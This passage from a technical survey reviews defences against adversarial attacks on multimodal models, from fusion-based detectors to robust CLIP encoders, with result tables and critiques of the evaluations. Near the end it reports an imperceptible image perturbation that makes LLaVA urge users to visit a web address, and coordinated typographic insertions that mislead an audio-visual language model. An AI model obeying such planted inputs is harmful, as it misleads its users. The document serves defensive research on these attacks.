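A network can lower the product penalised in the last row by shrinking its features toward zero instead of becoming less sensitive. That penalty was therefore rejected, even though it looks like the best defence and targets exactly the quantity in the attack formula. The perturbation budget is a share of the feature norm, so shrinking the features also shrinks the allowed perturbations, and a feature-space test can't detect the problem.

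To check, they attacked the inputs directly with λ = 0.1:

| Training | FGSM-RS | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-PCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise gradient norm × feature norm | 7.15% | 29.51% | 13.74% | 2.76% |
| Penalise every gradient norm (VARMAT) | 9.58% | 50.03% | 39.33% | 53.67% |

With FGSM-RS, the accuracy of the network trained with the rejected penalty drops from 75.83% under the feature-space attack to 7.15% under the input-space attack. The VARMAT network that produced the headline gain of 12.73 points also drops, from 68.49% to 9.58%. The other VARMAT networks keep much more of their accuracy. Some of these perturbations may exceed the natural range of the inputs, which would make the test harsher than a realistic attack. The comparison doesn't include networks trained without a penalty, so it doesn't establish that VARMAT improves robustness to changes in the actual video,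 sound or text.

### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues change the fusion step instead. They add a small network, the detector, that compares the encoded inputs and estimates which one an attacker has changed. For k inputs it gives k + 1 probabilities, the last of which means that all the inputs are clean. The model also has k + 1 small fusion networks, each of the first k leaving out one input and the last using all of them. The output is

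$$z_{\text{output}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i(z)$$

where z is the set of encoded inputs, o_i are the detector's probabilities and e_i are the fusion networks. If the detector gives a probability of 0.90 to an attack on video, then 90% of the weight goes to the network that sees only sound and text.

Training starts from an ordinary model and leaves its encoders unchanged. Each step works as follows:

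1. Encode the clean inputs, and train the detector to report no attack.
2. Attack each input in turn with PGD, computing the gradients through the whole model, including the detector.
3. Train the detector to name the attacked input, and train the fusion networks to give the right answer anyway.

The tests cover EPIC-Kitchens, car detection on the driving dataset KITTI, and positive or negative sentiment in the video reviews of CMU-MOSI. The score for KITTI is average precision, which combines how many cars the model finds with how many of its detections are real. Gated fusion is an earlier design that learns how much to use each input, and Yang and colleagues trained it on attacked inputs too. The last column comes from models that never use the attacked input:

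| Task | Attacked input | Ordinary fusion | Gated fusion | Odd-one-out fusion | Other two inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | frames | 0.0% | 6.2% | 16.8% | 21.9% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | motion | 0.0% | 14.3% | 22.1% | 23.8% |
| EPIC-Kitchens | sound | 0.0% | 7.0% | 22.1% | 25.6% |
| KITTI cars | camera | 14.3% | 57.2% | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| KITTI cars | laser depth map | 1.6% | 46.5% | 87.8% | 93.2% |
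| KITTI cars | stereo depth map | 3.6% | 41.6% | 89.8% | 92.8% |
| CMU-MOSI | sound | 56.9% | 69.3% | 73.2% | 78.6% |
| CMU-MOSI | video | 51.2% | 64.2% | 69.9% | 73.4% |
| CMU-MOSI | text | 39.5% | 59.4% | 66.1% | 69.8% |

Odd-one-out fusion scores within about 6 points of discarding the attacked input. On clean data, it loses 3 points on KITTI cars and gains slightly on the other two tasks. The attacker had access to the detector, so these results are more convincing than a test against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

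The method works better when the inputs share more information. KITTI's camera image and two depth maps describe the same scene, and the detector identified the attacked input in more than 93% of cases. On EPIC-Kitchens, where sound and motion share less information, it identified the attacked input in 73% to 89% of cases and recognised only 67% of clean clips as clean, compared with 25% for random guessing.

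To check that detection matters, Yang and colleagues replaced the detector with a random one. On EPIC-Kitchens, accuracy under every attack fell back to 0.0%. But on CMU-MOSI, the random version scored 74.5% under the attack on sound, slightly more than the trained one, so at least part of the gain there has another cause.

Leaving the encoders unchanged can save a lot of training. On KITTI, only 3.3% of the parameters need adversarial training, though on EPIC-Kitchens the fusion part makes up 65% of the model. The bigger restriction is the threat model, in which the attacker can change only one of at least three inputs. If an attacker changed two inputs so that they agreed on a wrong answer, the clean input would be the one that disagreed.

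### Penalising the branch under attack

When a defender knows in advance which part of a model the attacker will target, a simpler term can reduce the model's reliance on it. Akumalla, Haney and Bazhenov (2020), in *Contextual Fusion For Adversarial Robustness*, combine two image networks of the same design. Earlier training on ImageNet prepared one to recognise objects (the foreground), and training on a collection of places prepared the other to recognise scenes (the background). A final linear layer reads 512 features from each, and its loss is

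$$\mathrm{CE} + \alpha\,\|\theta_{fg}\|_2^2$$

where θ_fg contains the final layer's weights on the foreground features. As with the linear classifier earlier, the damage from an ℓ2 attack on the foreground features is proportional to the length of the foreground part of the weight vector, so smaller weights limit it. The background weights don't matter, because this attacker can't reach them.

Akumalla and colleagues tested the idea with FGSM attacks on 7,500 photographs in 24 classes from MS COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. With α = 10, the combined model was nearly as robust as the background network alone and stayed accurate on clean images. It also beat adversarial retraining at every attack strength they tried.

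But they computed the perturbations on the foreground network alone. Both networks read the same photograph, so an attacker who knows about the combined model can use gradients from both. These results therefore measure how well the foreground attack transfers to the background network, and a white-box attack on the combined model could do far more damage.

The background must also contain useful information. On CIFAR-10, whose small pictures show little besides the object, the background network had about 60% clean accuracy, compared with 85% for the foreground network. Without the penalty, the combined model relied mostly on the foreground and was barely more robust than the foreground network alone. A larger α would make it rely more on the much less accurate background network.

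### Random filters and attention noise

*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (Dhar, Zaidi and Haghighat, 2026) introduces Robust-MAIL, a network for medical images such as scans, X-rays and photographs of skin. It has a branch for each kind of image and uses attention to share information between branches. To resist attacks, it replaces some of the learned convolution filters with filters drawn at random from a normal distribution, and it adds noise to the attention maps. Adversarial training adapts the rest of the network to this randomness. The network draws new filters and noise each time it classifies an image, so a perturbation made for one draw has to work on another.

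They compared Robust-MAIL with six earlier defences built into the same underlying network. These are some of the results with ε = 4/255, where the best earlier defence can differ from cell to cell:

| Dataset | PGD, best earlier defence | PGD, Robust-MAIL | AutoAttack, best earlier defence | AutoAttack, Robust-MAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 60.8% | 65.6% | 69.2% | 78.6% |
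| Tuberculosis X-rays | 86.2% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 92.3% |
| CBIS-DDSM (mammograms) | 52.3% | 54.3% | 68.1% | 70.5% |
| PathMNIST (tissue slides) | 43.4% | 45.7% | 55.8% | 58.3% |

AutoAttack is usually a stronger attack than PGD, but accuracy is higher under AutoAttack in every row because Dhar and colleagues ran it on a different network, a ResNet-101, and transferred the perturbations to the defended one. These figures are therefore not comparable with the earlier AutoAttack results for image classifiers, where the attack had access to the defended network.

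Their PGD attack is also weak. The reported step size is 10/255, more than twice the budget, so each step moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of its allowed range. Even over 100 steps, the attack can't make the small corrections that normally distinguish PGD from FGSM. Dhar and colleagues also don't report testing an attack that averages the gradient over many random draws to find perturbations that work on most of them.

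In a test of the separate parts, accuracy under attack on HAM10000 was 0% without any random component, 48.3% with attention noise alone and 65.6% with all parts. These results suggest that the randomness helps a great deal, but they also fit the possibility that the attack fails mainly because the network changes after the attacker has computed the gradients. The lead over the six earlier defences is better evidence for the design, since several of them also use randomness, but that lead is only 2 to 5 points under PGD in the table.

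### Does another modality help or harm?

If an attacker can reach every input, adding a modality gives the model more evidence for the right answer but also gives the attacker another input to perturb. Suppose a video model has a margin of 1.0 on some clip and an attack can remove 1.2, leaving −0.2. Adding sound raises the original margin to 1.5. If an attack on the sound can remove only 0.2, the model still classifies the clip correctly, with a margin of 1.5 − 1.4 = 0.1. If that attack can remove 0.8, the margin falls to −0.5, which is worse than without sound. When margins and attack effects add in this way, a modality improves robustness only if it adds more margin than the attacker can remove through it.

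Tian and Xu (2021), in *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, measured both effects on MIT-MUSIC, which contains videos of solo instruments, and Kinetics-Sounds, which contains clips of human activities. They attacked a visual-only network and one that uses both a video frame and its sound, using FGSM with a budget of 0.06 for each input:

| Attacked input | MIT-MUSIC, visual only | MIT-MUSIC, with sound | Kinetics-Sounds, visual only | Kinetics-Sounds, with sound |
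|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.73% | 88.46% | 66.08% | 72.42% |
| Sound | 81.73% | 51.92% | 66.08% | 36.40% |
| Picture | 11.54% | 45.19% | 18.72% | 26.35% |
| Both | 11.54% | 15.38% | 18.72% | 8.09% |

Adding sound raises clean accuracy by 6 or 7 points, but lowers accuracy by about 30 points when the attacker can change only the sound. When the attacker can change both inputs, sound seems to help on MIT-MUSIC and harm on Kinetics-Sounds. The MIT-MUSIC test set has only 104 videos, so the difference there is four videos. The harm on Kinetics-Sounds is more convincing because it is based on about 3,100 clips.

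It is less certain that sound helps when only the picture is attacked. Another FGSM table in the paper gives the combined network's accuracy under this attack as 25.00% on MIT-MUSIC and 15.08% on Kinetics-Sounds, and the second figure would put it below the visual-only network. Under PGD on both inputs, the combined network's accuracy was 0.00% and 0.77%, so without a defence there is almost no robustness to compare.

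How a network combines its inputs affects these results. With both inputs under attack, accuracy on MIT-MUSIC was 15.38% when the network concatenated the features and 3.85% when it added them. Tian and Xu suggest that mixing the modalities more thoroughly makes a network easier to attack, though the evidence again comes from only a dozen videos.

Their defence adds the cosine similarity between the audio and visual features to the loss, so training pushes the two apart. They expected the opposite term, which pulls the features together, to discard information that only one modality carries. They also rebuild each set of features at test time as a combination of a few features from clean training videos, which should remove some of the perturbation. On MIT-MUSIC under FGSM:

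| Training | Clean | Sound attacked | Picture attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.46% | 51.92% | 45.19% | 15.38% |
| Pull features together | 89.42% | 52.88% | 45.19% | 31.73% |
| Push features apart | 91.35% | 70.19% | 46.15% | 36.54% |
| Push apart and rebuild | 90.38% | 73.08% | 53.85% | 42.31% |
| PCL, an earlier defence | 83.65% | 81.73% | 37.50% | 36.54% |

PCL, which groups the features of each class tightly, shows that a network can score well without becoming more robust in general. It loses only 2 points when an attacker changes the sound, because it has almost stopped using it. Its clean accuracy is close to that of the visual-only network. Tian and Xu therefore also report a score that adds clean accuracy to average accuracy under attack. On this score, their full defence improves on the undefended network by 20.8 points and PCL by 9.6. The score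 reduces the reward for ignoring a modality but doesn't remove it. On Kinetics-Sounds, dropping the sound still beats the undefended network by 4.6 points.

Odd-one-out fusion needs inputs to share information, but they can do so without having similar features, so pushing features apart need not conflict with it. Yang and colleagues found that their detector worked better on separately encoded features than on predictions already in a common form. On EPIC-Kitchens, it detected 73% of attacks on the frames with the separate features and 55% with the predictions.

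Later work uses stronger attacks on both modalities. *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) introduces one attack that exploits the similarity between consecutive moments of a video and another that creates a mismatch between the sound and picture. Its defence is adversarial training on both modalities, with a more efficient way to create the perturbations and a curriculum for the training attacks. The paper reports large improvements in robustness and training efficiency on Kinetics-Sounds.

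An attacker can also make the two modalities agree on the same wrong answer. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tests this on language models that take video and sound, by inserting misleading content into one input or both. When both insertions pointed to the same wrong answer, the attack on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-preview succeeded on 9.27% of questions about the picture and 19.85% of questions about the sound, more than an insertion in either input alone. These insertions aren't limited by a norm budget, so the results provide little evidence about PGD. But they do show a problem for any defence that looks for disagreement between inputs, because coordinated insertions make the inputs agree.

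## Image-and-text encoders: loss terms for attacks on both sides

CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, encodes an image and a sentence separately and measures how well they match. An attacker can break the match by changing either one, so training only on attacked images leaves the model vulnerable to attacks on the text.

### How CLIP matches images with text

CLIP has a vision encoder, which turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. These vectors are the embeddings. OpenAI trained both encoders on 400 million images with their captions. For a batch of N pairs, the image half of the loss is

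$$L_{\text{img}}(I,T) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(S(I_i,T_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(S(I_i,T_j)/\tau\big)}$$

S is the cosine similarity between an image's embedding and a caption's embedding, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. CLIP's contrastive training loss averages two terms. The first is low when each image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the second is low when each caption is much more similar to its own image than to the other images.

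CLIP can then classify images without any training on the classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The developer writes a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the sentence most similar to the image. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to the dog sentence and 0.26 to the cat sentence. With τ = 0.01, the dog gets a probability of about 98%. If an attack lowers the dog similarity to 0.27 and raises the cat similarity to 0.29, the dog's probability falls to 12%.

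### What an attack on each side does

Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, attacked CLIP in three ways. Their image attack is PGD with 100 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255. Their text attack, BERT-Attack, replaces one token of the class sentence, usually in the class name, with a plausible substitute. Their joint attack combines the two. Undefended CLIP had these accuracies:

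| Dataset | Classes | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 88.56% | 9.32% | 79.74% | 11.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 62.28% | 4.59% | 37.24% | 2.42% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 59.46% | 1.93% | 19.67% | 2.18% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 59.16% | 0.79% | 13.65% | 1.80% |

The text attack does more damage when there are more classes, presumably because a changed class name is then more likely to end up close to another class. Accuracy is higher under the joint attack than under the image attack on three of the four datasets, which means the joint attack isn't as strong as it could be. An attacker who can change both inputs can leave the text alone, so the best joint attack would do at least as much damage as the image attack.

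Whether text attacks matter depends on who writes the text. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues point out in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment* that a classifier's class sentences can stay inside the system, where an attacker can't reach them. For search, however, Waseda, Tejero-de-Pablos and Echizen (2024) describe in *Multimodal Adversarial Defense for Vision-Language Models by Leveraging One-To-Many Relationships* an attacker who alters images or descriptions to push an item up or down the rankings.

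### TeCoA and the embedding-space approach

Most defences for CLIP build on TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022. It puts an image attack inside CLIP's own loss:

$$\min_{\theta_I}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,T)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{img}}(I+\delta,\,T) \Big]$$

Here T is the sentence for the correct class and θ_I contains the vision encoder's weights. This is ordinary adversarial training with PGD, except that the text encoder supplies the classes. TeCoA never changes the text, and its original form never updates the text encoder.

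Training on both sides is older than TeCoA. *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced VILLA to improve accuracy on clean inputs. VILLA perturbs the features of image regions and the vectors of words, one modality at a time. Its loss adds two terms to the ordinary loss, the cross-entropy on perturbed inputs and a KL term similar to the one in TRADES. VILLA raised the accuracy of the large UNITER model from 74.02% to 74.87% on a question-answering test and from 62.8% to 65.7% on a visual reasoning test. These gains aren't evidence of resistance to word substitution, since VILLA doesn't train on it.

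### MMCoA's two losses

MMCoA, the method of Zhou and colleagues, trains both encoders against both kinds of attack:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{img}}(I',\,T) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{img}}(I,\,T')$$

I′ is the attacked image and T′ is the attacked class sentence. The first term pulls attacked images toward the clean text, as in TeCoA, and the second pulls attacked text toward the clean images. The clean side of each term is a fixed target. Training uses ten-step PGD at 1/255 on images and BERT-Attack on text. The tests use the same attacks but run the image attack for longer.

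When training and testing use the same dataset, these are the accuracies with TeCoA and then with MMCoA:

| Dataset | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.88% → 96.17% | 85.06% → 84.55% | 92.04% → 96.16% | 79.53% → 84.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.01% → 81.51% | 60.71% → 59.50% | 56.96% → 75.38% | 44.34% → 55.13% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 66.25% → 76.11% | 49.01% → 53.97% | 25.09% → 54.13% | 19.80% → 39.19% |
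| ImageNet | 63.29% → 67.79% | 41.47% → 46.58% | 15.84% → 41.34% | 11.96% → 30.02% |

Against image attacks, TeCoA does slightly better on the two datasets with few classes. Against text attacks, MMCoA's text term works better alone than with the image term, with 50.75% accuracy on ImageNet compared with 41.34%. But the text term alone gives only 3.14% accuracy under the image attack, so it makes sense only where an attacker can't change the image.

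Zhou and colleagues also tested the image term alone. Under the image attack on Tiny-ImageNet, it reached 22.11%, compared with 53.97% for both terms and 49.01% for their TeCoA network. The image term is essentially TeCoA's loss, and it may have scored lower because they tuned TeCoA's learning rate and training length separately. The 5-point lead over TeCoA is therefore a better estimate of what the text term adds than the 32-point lead over the image term alone.

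MMCoA's advantage over TeCoA shrinks on datasets that weren't used in training. Zhou and colleagues trained on all of ImageNet and applied the joint attack to ImageNet and 14 other datasets, including pets, food, aircraft and satellite images. On ImageNet, MMCoA's accuracy was 22.89% and TeCoA's was 11.96%. Averaged over the other 14, MMCoA's was 21.9% and TeCoA's was 20.5%. TeCoA did better on four of the 14, including a dataset of textures, where it scored 15.05% against MMCoA's 7.71%. MMCoA's lead on the 14 datasets was larger, about 3.5 points, when training used only five or fifty images per class.

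MMCoA compares even less favourably with the other methods under single attacks on the unseen datasets. With the full ImageNet training set, TeCoA slightly outperformed it against image attacks. Against text attacks, MMCoA came first only with the full training set, while ordinary fine-tuning on clean pairs did best with few images per class. TeCoA did no better on average against text attacks than undefended CLIP. Zhou and colleagues conclude that none of the methods tested gives much protection against text attacks when the new dataset differs a lot from the training one. Training with MMCoA also lowered average clean accuracy over all 15 datasets, from 63.05% for the original CLIP to 54.62%.

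Some evidence suggests that the gains carry over to Co-Attack, another joint attack. Co-Attack first changes the text, then searches for an image change that takes the new text into account. Under this attack, MMCoA reached 60.40% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 48.13% for TeCoA.

### Adversarial training for retrieval

In image-text retrieval, the model must find the right caption for an image or the right image for a caption. Performance is usually measured by recall@1, the share of queries whose top result is correct. Waseda and colleagues designed multimodal adversarial training (MAT) for this task. With CLIP, each step works as follows:

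1. Replace one word of the caption, using BERT-Attack, to make the caption less similar to its image.
2. Run two steps of PGD on the image, within 2/255, to make it less similar to the changed caption.
3. Update both encoders with CLIP's loss on the changed image and the changed caption.

MAT pairs an attacked image with attacked text. This pairing works in retrieval, although Zhou and colleagues had rejected it as offering no useful guidance. Neither team tested the two pairings side by side.

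The main test is SGA, a joint attack that searches over sets of images and captions instead of single pairs. It has the same limits as the training attack, 2/255 and one word, so it tests a new search method but not a new threat model. The table gives recall@1 for finding captions on Flickr30k, a dataset of everyday photographs. FARE trains only on attacked images, and the TeCoA row is a version that Waseda and colleagues adapted to retrieval. The last row adds four more human captions per image to MAT:

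| Training | Clean | Image attack | Text attack | SGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75.4% | 0.6% |
| FARE | 75.9% | 69.7% | 53.2% | 27.1% |
| TeCoA for retrieval | 83.1% | 77.7% | 64.7% | 27.5% |
| MAT | 83.7% | 77.4% | 72.2% | 37.5% |
| MAT with more captions | 85.7% | 82.0% | 77.6% | 45.6% |

MAT scores 10 points higher than TeCoA under the joint attack and almost as high under the image attack. Ordinary fine-tuning still does better than MAT under the text attack, because its clean score is much higher. On COCO, a larger captioning dataset, MAT beats ordinary fine-tuning under the text attack as well, 42.9% to 36.9%.

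Replacing the text attack with random word edits, such as swapping or deleting words, keeps about three quarters of the improvement over TeCoA, which leaves the text alone. When Waseda and colleagues replaced BERT-Attack this way and kept a ten-step image attack, recall under SGA was 36.0%, compared with 38.5% with BERT-Attack and 27.5% for TeCoA. Random edits with a two-step image attack also cut the time per training step to 41% of MAT's, so a developer with limited compute should probably start with that combination.

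The choice of image attack matters more than whether training perturbs the text or the image first, which makes little difference. If PGD pushes the image away from its clean embedding instead of away from the caption, recall under SGA falls from 37.5% to 16.2%.

MAT also beats the adapted TeCoA on two other image-and-text models, ALBEF and BLIP. On COCO, it raises ALBEF's recall under SGA from 14.2% to 31.2%. But an image-only defence can do better when only the image can be attacked. When BLIP writes captions, its only input is an image, and one such defence, FARE, scores 77.8 on a standard measure of caption quality, compared with 74.4 for MAT.

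These retrieval experiments train and test on the same dataset, so they don't show whether MAT's gains carry over to a new one. MMCoA offers a limited comparison across datasets. After training on ImageNet, it found the right COCO caption for 13.22% of images under Co-Attack, compared with 10.94% for TeCoA. When finding images from captions, both scored about 7.4%.

### Why one caption per image isn't enough

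A photograph of a man with glasses and an orange hat may have only the caption "a man with glasses". The caption "a man in an orange hat" would also be correct, but the model isn't trained on it. Waseda and colleagues argue that adversarial training with single captions therefore poorly captures which images and sentences belong together, so they add more captions for each image or more images for each caption.

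Captions written by people helped most, as the last row of the table shows. Captions from another model raised recall under SGA on Flickr30k to 40.3%, and random word edits raised it to 39.1%. New images helped less: variants that an image generator made from the original picture and caption gave 39.3%, while images made from the caption alone gave 37.9%, barely better than MAT. Waseda and colleagues find that useful additions match the image or caption they are paired with, differ enough from the original, and still look like the original data. Images have so much more detail than sentences that it is hard to vary them and keep them looking like the original data. Adding both captions and images did no better than adding captions alone.

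To separate the effect of pairing from the effect of having more data, they started from 30,000 COCO pairs and added 60,000 new images and 60,000 new captions. They used these either as separate pairs or by matching each original image with several captions and each original caption with several images. Each cell gives recall@1 in the two retrieval directions:

| Training data | Clean | SGA |
|---|---|---|
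| 30,000 original pairs | 45.0%, 32.0% | 10.8%, 7.3% |
| Additions as separate pairs | 50.2%, 36.4% | 15.5%, 10.6% |
| Additions matched with the originals | 54.6%, 39.0% | 16.3%, 11.4% |
| 90,000 original pairs | 53.9%, 39.8% | 16.1%, 11.8% |

Waseda and colleagues say that matching several captions to an image improves robustness substantially more than adding separate pairs. Under the SGA attack, though, matching adds only 0.8 points in each direction, while the extra data adds 4.7 and 3.3. Matching helps clean recall much more. The additions are still useful in practice, since they work about as well as tripling the number of original pairs.

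### Matching groups of embeddings

Dong and colleagues also train on several versions of each input, but they match the versions as a group. They noticed that with TeCoA, altered copies of test images lose accuracy faster than the originals as the attack gets stronger. Their method makes 20 variants of each image and 20 rewordings of each class sentence, such as "This is a picture of a lion". It then finds the main directions in which each group of embeddings lies. These directions span a subspace, and the distance between two subspaces is

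$$d^2 = \big\| U U^{\top} - V V^{\top} \big\|_F^2$$

where the columns of U and V are the main directions of the two groups. If each group has one main direction and the two directions are 30° apart, d² = 2 sin² 30° = 0.5. It is 0 if they coincide and 2 if they are at right angles. Training brings an image's subspace close to that of its class and pushes it away from other classes and from negated sentences such as "This is not a photo of a lion".

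Finding the exact directions is slow and makes gradients unstable, so Dong and colleagues replace UUᵀ with I − (I − Σ)^η, where Σ is the group's scaled covariance matrix. With η = 20, a direction of strength 0.3 gets a weight of 0.999 and one of strength 0.01 gets 0.18, so the main directions count almost fully and the rest count much less. Comparing the covariance matrices directly instead lowers average accuracy under PGD from 43.88% to 40.86%.

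The training attack takes three PGD steps. It finds one perturbation for an image and all its variants, within 1/255, and another for the vectors of the class sentences. An extra term pulls the attacked groups, including those from the intermediate steps, back toward the clean ones. Only the vision encoder learns. After training on ImageNet, these are the average accuracies on 15 datasets. PMG-FT is an earlier method that uses the original CLIP to guide training:

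| Method | Clean | PGD (image) | AutoAttack (image) | BERT-Attack (text) | SGA (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 52.62% | 38.91% | 37.62% | 36.22% | 25.14% |
| FARE | 59.67% | 37.93% | 37.18% | 35.76% | 24.87% |
| PMG-FT | 57.36% | 39.72% | 38.09% | 37.25% | 26.76% |
| Subspace alignment | 61.70% | 43.88% | 42.18% | 40.83% | 29.51% |

Subspace alignment's gain under image attacks carries over to unseen datasets. It has the highest PGD accuracy on all 14 and leads PMG-FT by an average of 3.9 points. AutoAttack lowers its accuracy by less than 2 points, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain.

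The evidence on text attacks is weaker. The method leads PMG-FT by 3.6 points under BERT-Attack, but it leads by 4.3 points on clean inputs, so its advantage under attack may only reflect a higher starting score. The comparison under text and joint attacks also omits MMCoA, the obvious baseline.

Twenty variants aren't essential. With five, accuracy under PGD is 42.95% and an epoch takes 65 minutes instead of 96.

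### TIMA's margins for larger attacks

A defence that trains at 1/255 may fail against larger changes. When Dong and colleagues raised the test budget to 4/255, their lead over TeCoA shrank from 5.0 points to 1.1. Ma, Cheng and colleagues, in *TIMA*, try to prepare for larger budgets without training on them. They found that going from a small attack to a larger one shifts the gap between the best wrong class and the correct class by a fairly stable amount during training. Their loss therefore requires the correct class to win by a margin. For an attacked image z, a correct class y and a wrong class k, the new decision boundary is

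$$s(z,t_y) - s(z,t_k) = m\,\big(1 - s(t_y,t_k)\big)$$

where t is a class's text embedding, s is cosine similarity and m is a constant. With m = 0.1, the correct class needs a lead of 0.04 over a class whose text similarity to it is 0.6, and only 0.01 over a class whose similarity is 0.9. Ma and colleagues say the margin is larger for similar classes because attacks confuse those most, but their formula does the opposite. This casts doubt on their explanation, though not on the measured results.

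TIMA also adjusts the text embeddings to spread the classes apart, while a KL term keeps the predictions on clean images close to those of the original CLIP. An earlier method, LAAT, spread the classes without such a term and lost much more clean accuracy.

Ma and colleagues trained on Tiny-ImageNet with two-step PGD at 1/255. These are average accuracies under PGD on that dataset and 13 others:

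| Method | Clean | 1/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 67.76% | 8.37% | 6.57% |
| TeCoA | 53.81% | 28.00% | 8.35% |
| LAAT | 47.78% | 26.05% | 11.70% |
| TIMA | 59.31% | 32.69% | 21.65% |

At a perturbation size of 1/255, TIMA and TeCoA perform equally well on Tiny-ImageNet, and TIMA leads by an average of 5 points on the other 13 datasets. MMCoA's advantage, by contrast, was mostly on the training dataset.

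The large gain at 8/255 is less certain. Undefended CLIP classifies 3.95% of food photographs correctly at 1/255 and 10.10% at 8/255. Accuracy can't rise like this with a good search, because an attacker with a larger budget can always reuse the smaller perturbation. PGD probably searched poorly at the larger budget, so TIMA's true accuracy there may be well below 21.65%. The tests also attack only the image, so they don't measure robustness to changed text, even though TIMA tunes the text embeddings.

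### Six modalities with frozen encoders

Some newer encoders map more than images and text to one space. Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, studied ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind, which together handle images, video, sound, thermal images, 3D point clouds and recordings from event cameras (sensors that register changes in brightness). Under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255, UniBind's accuracy fell by 100% on point clouds, 95% on images, 89% on sound, 78% on thermal images and 51% on video. Images lost more than sound, although Liao and colleagues describe the non-visual modalities as especially vulnerable. This ranking is only a rough guide, because the same budget means something different for a photograph and a sound recording.

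Retraining such an encoder could disturb the match between its modalities. Liao and colleagues therefore freeze the encoders and the class embeddings, and attach a small network, or head, to each modality's encoder. A head first learns to reproduce the encoder's output on clean inputs. It then trains on attacked inputs with one of three losses:

- The squared distance between the attacked input's embedding and its clean embedding.
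- Cross-entropy, using the similarity to each fixed class embedding as the logits.
- A contrastive loss that pulls clean and attacked examples of the same class together and pushes other classes away.

The squared distance needs no labels. Liao and colleagues say the contrastive loss doesn't need them either, but their formula uses class labels to decide which examples belong together.

Liao and colleagues train the heads on a gradient attack from AutoAttack at 8/255 and test them on the full AutoAttack set at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They report gains of up to 47.3 points at 4/255, with less than 1% of the parameters trained and little or no loss of performance on clean inputs. The 47.3-point gain is the best result across modalities and models, so a developer shouldn't expect it for every input. It is also a poor guide to new datasets, because the training and test examples come from the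 same benchmarks. For sound, they trained on the whole dataset, so the test may include clips used in training.

With separate heads, adding protection for one modality takes little compute, but training the sound head doesn't protect against attacks on images. A head also can't recover information that the frozen encoder has lost. If an attack gives a recording of a dog the same embedding as a clean recording of a siren, no head can tell them apart.

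## Language models that take images: choosing and training the vision encoder

Many language models that answer questions about pictures reuse CLIP's vision encoder, so an image that fools the encoder can also make the model give a wrong answer. A developer can replace the encoder with a more robust one that produces nearly the same vectors, without changing the rest of the model. The developer can also choose a robust encoder that produces different vectors and retrain the rest of the model to use them.

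### How an image attack changes the answer

LLaVA, an openly available model of this kind, has three parts. CLIP's vision encoder turns the image into vectors, and a small projection layer converts them into the form that a language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, reads the result along with the user's question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For an image x, a question p and a correct answer y, the training loss is

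$$L(x,p,y) = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},\,x,\,p)$$

If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the three tokens of a correct answer, the loss is about 1.02. The first stage of training fits the projection layer to captioned images. The second, instruction tuning, trains the projection layer and the language model on questions and answers. The vision encoder stays frozen in both stages.

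An attacker with white-box access backpropagates this loss through all three parts to the pixels. If the resulting perturbation cuts the third token's probability from 0.5 to 0.05, the loss rises to 3.32. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for a sentence the attacker chooses. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which changing each pixel in a photograph of a busy street by at most 4/255 makes LLaVA tell the user to visit a web address.

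The language model receives the encoder's vectors, not the pixels, so a perturbation can affect it only through those vectors. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested how much the encoder matters by moving attacked images between models that share a language model but have different encoders. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with human-written ones, gives rare phrases more weight, and can exceed 100. An attack computed on the ordinary LLaVA cut that model's score on COCO from 126.5 to 2.0. On the same attacked images, a version with a robust encoder called FARE scored 114.1, close to its clean score of about 117. Sharing a language model therefore did little to help the attack transfer.

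### FARE and encoders that stay close to CLIP

LLaVA can perform poorly with an encoder trained by TeCoA, the method that trains CLIP's vision encoder on attacked images and class names. Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons. Training against a fixed list of classes can distort the vectors for everything outside the list. TeCoA's loss also depends on cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 5 apart, so LLaVA's projection layer would treat them as different inputs.

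FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) avoids both problems by using the original encoder's output as the target:

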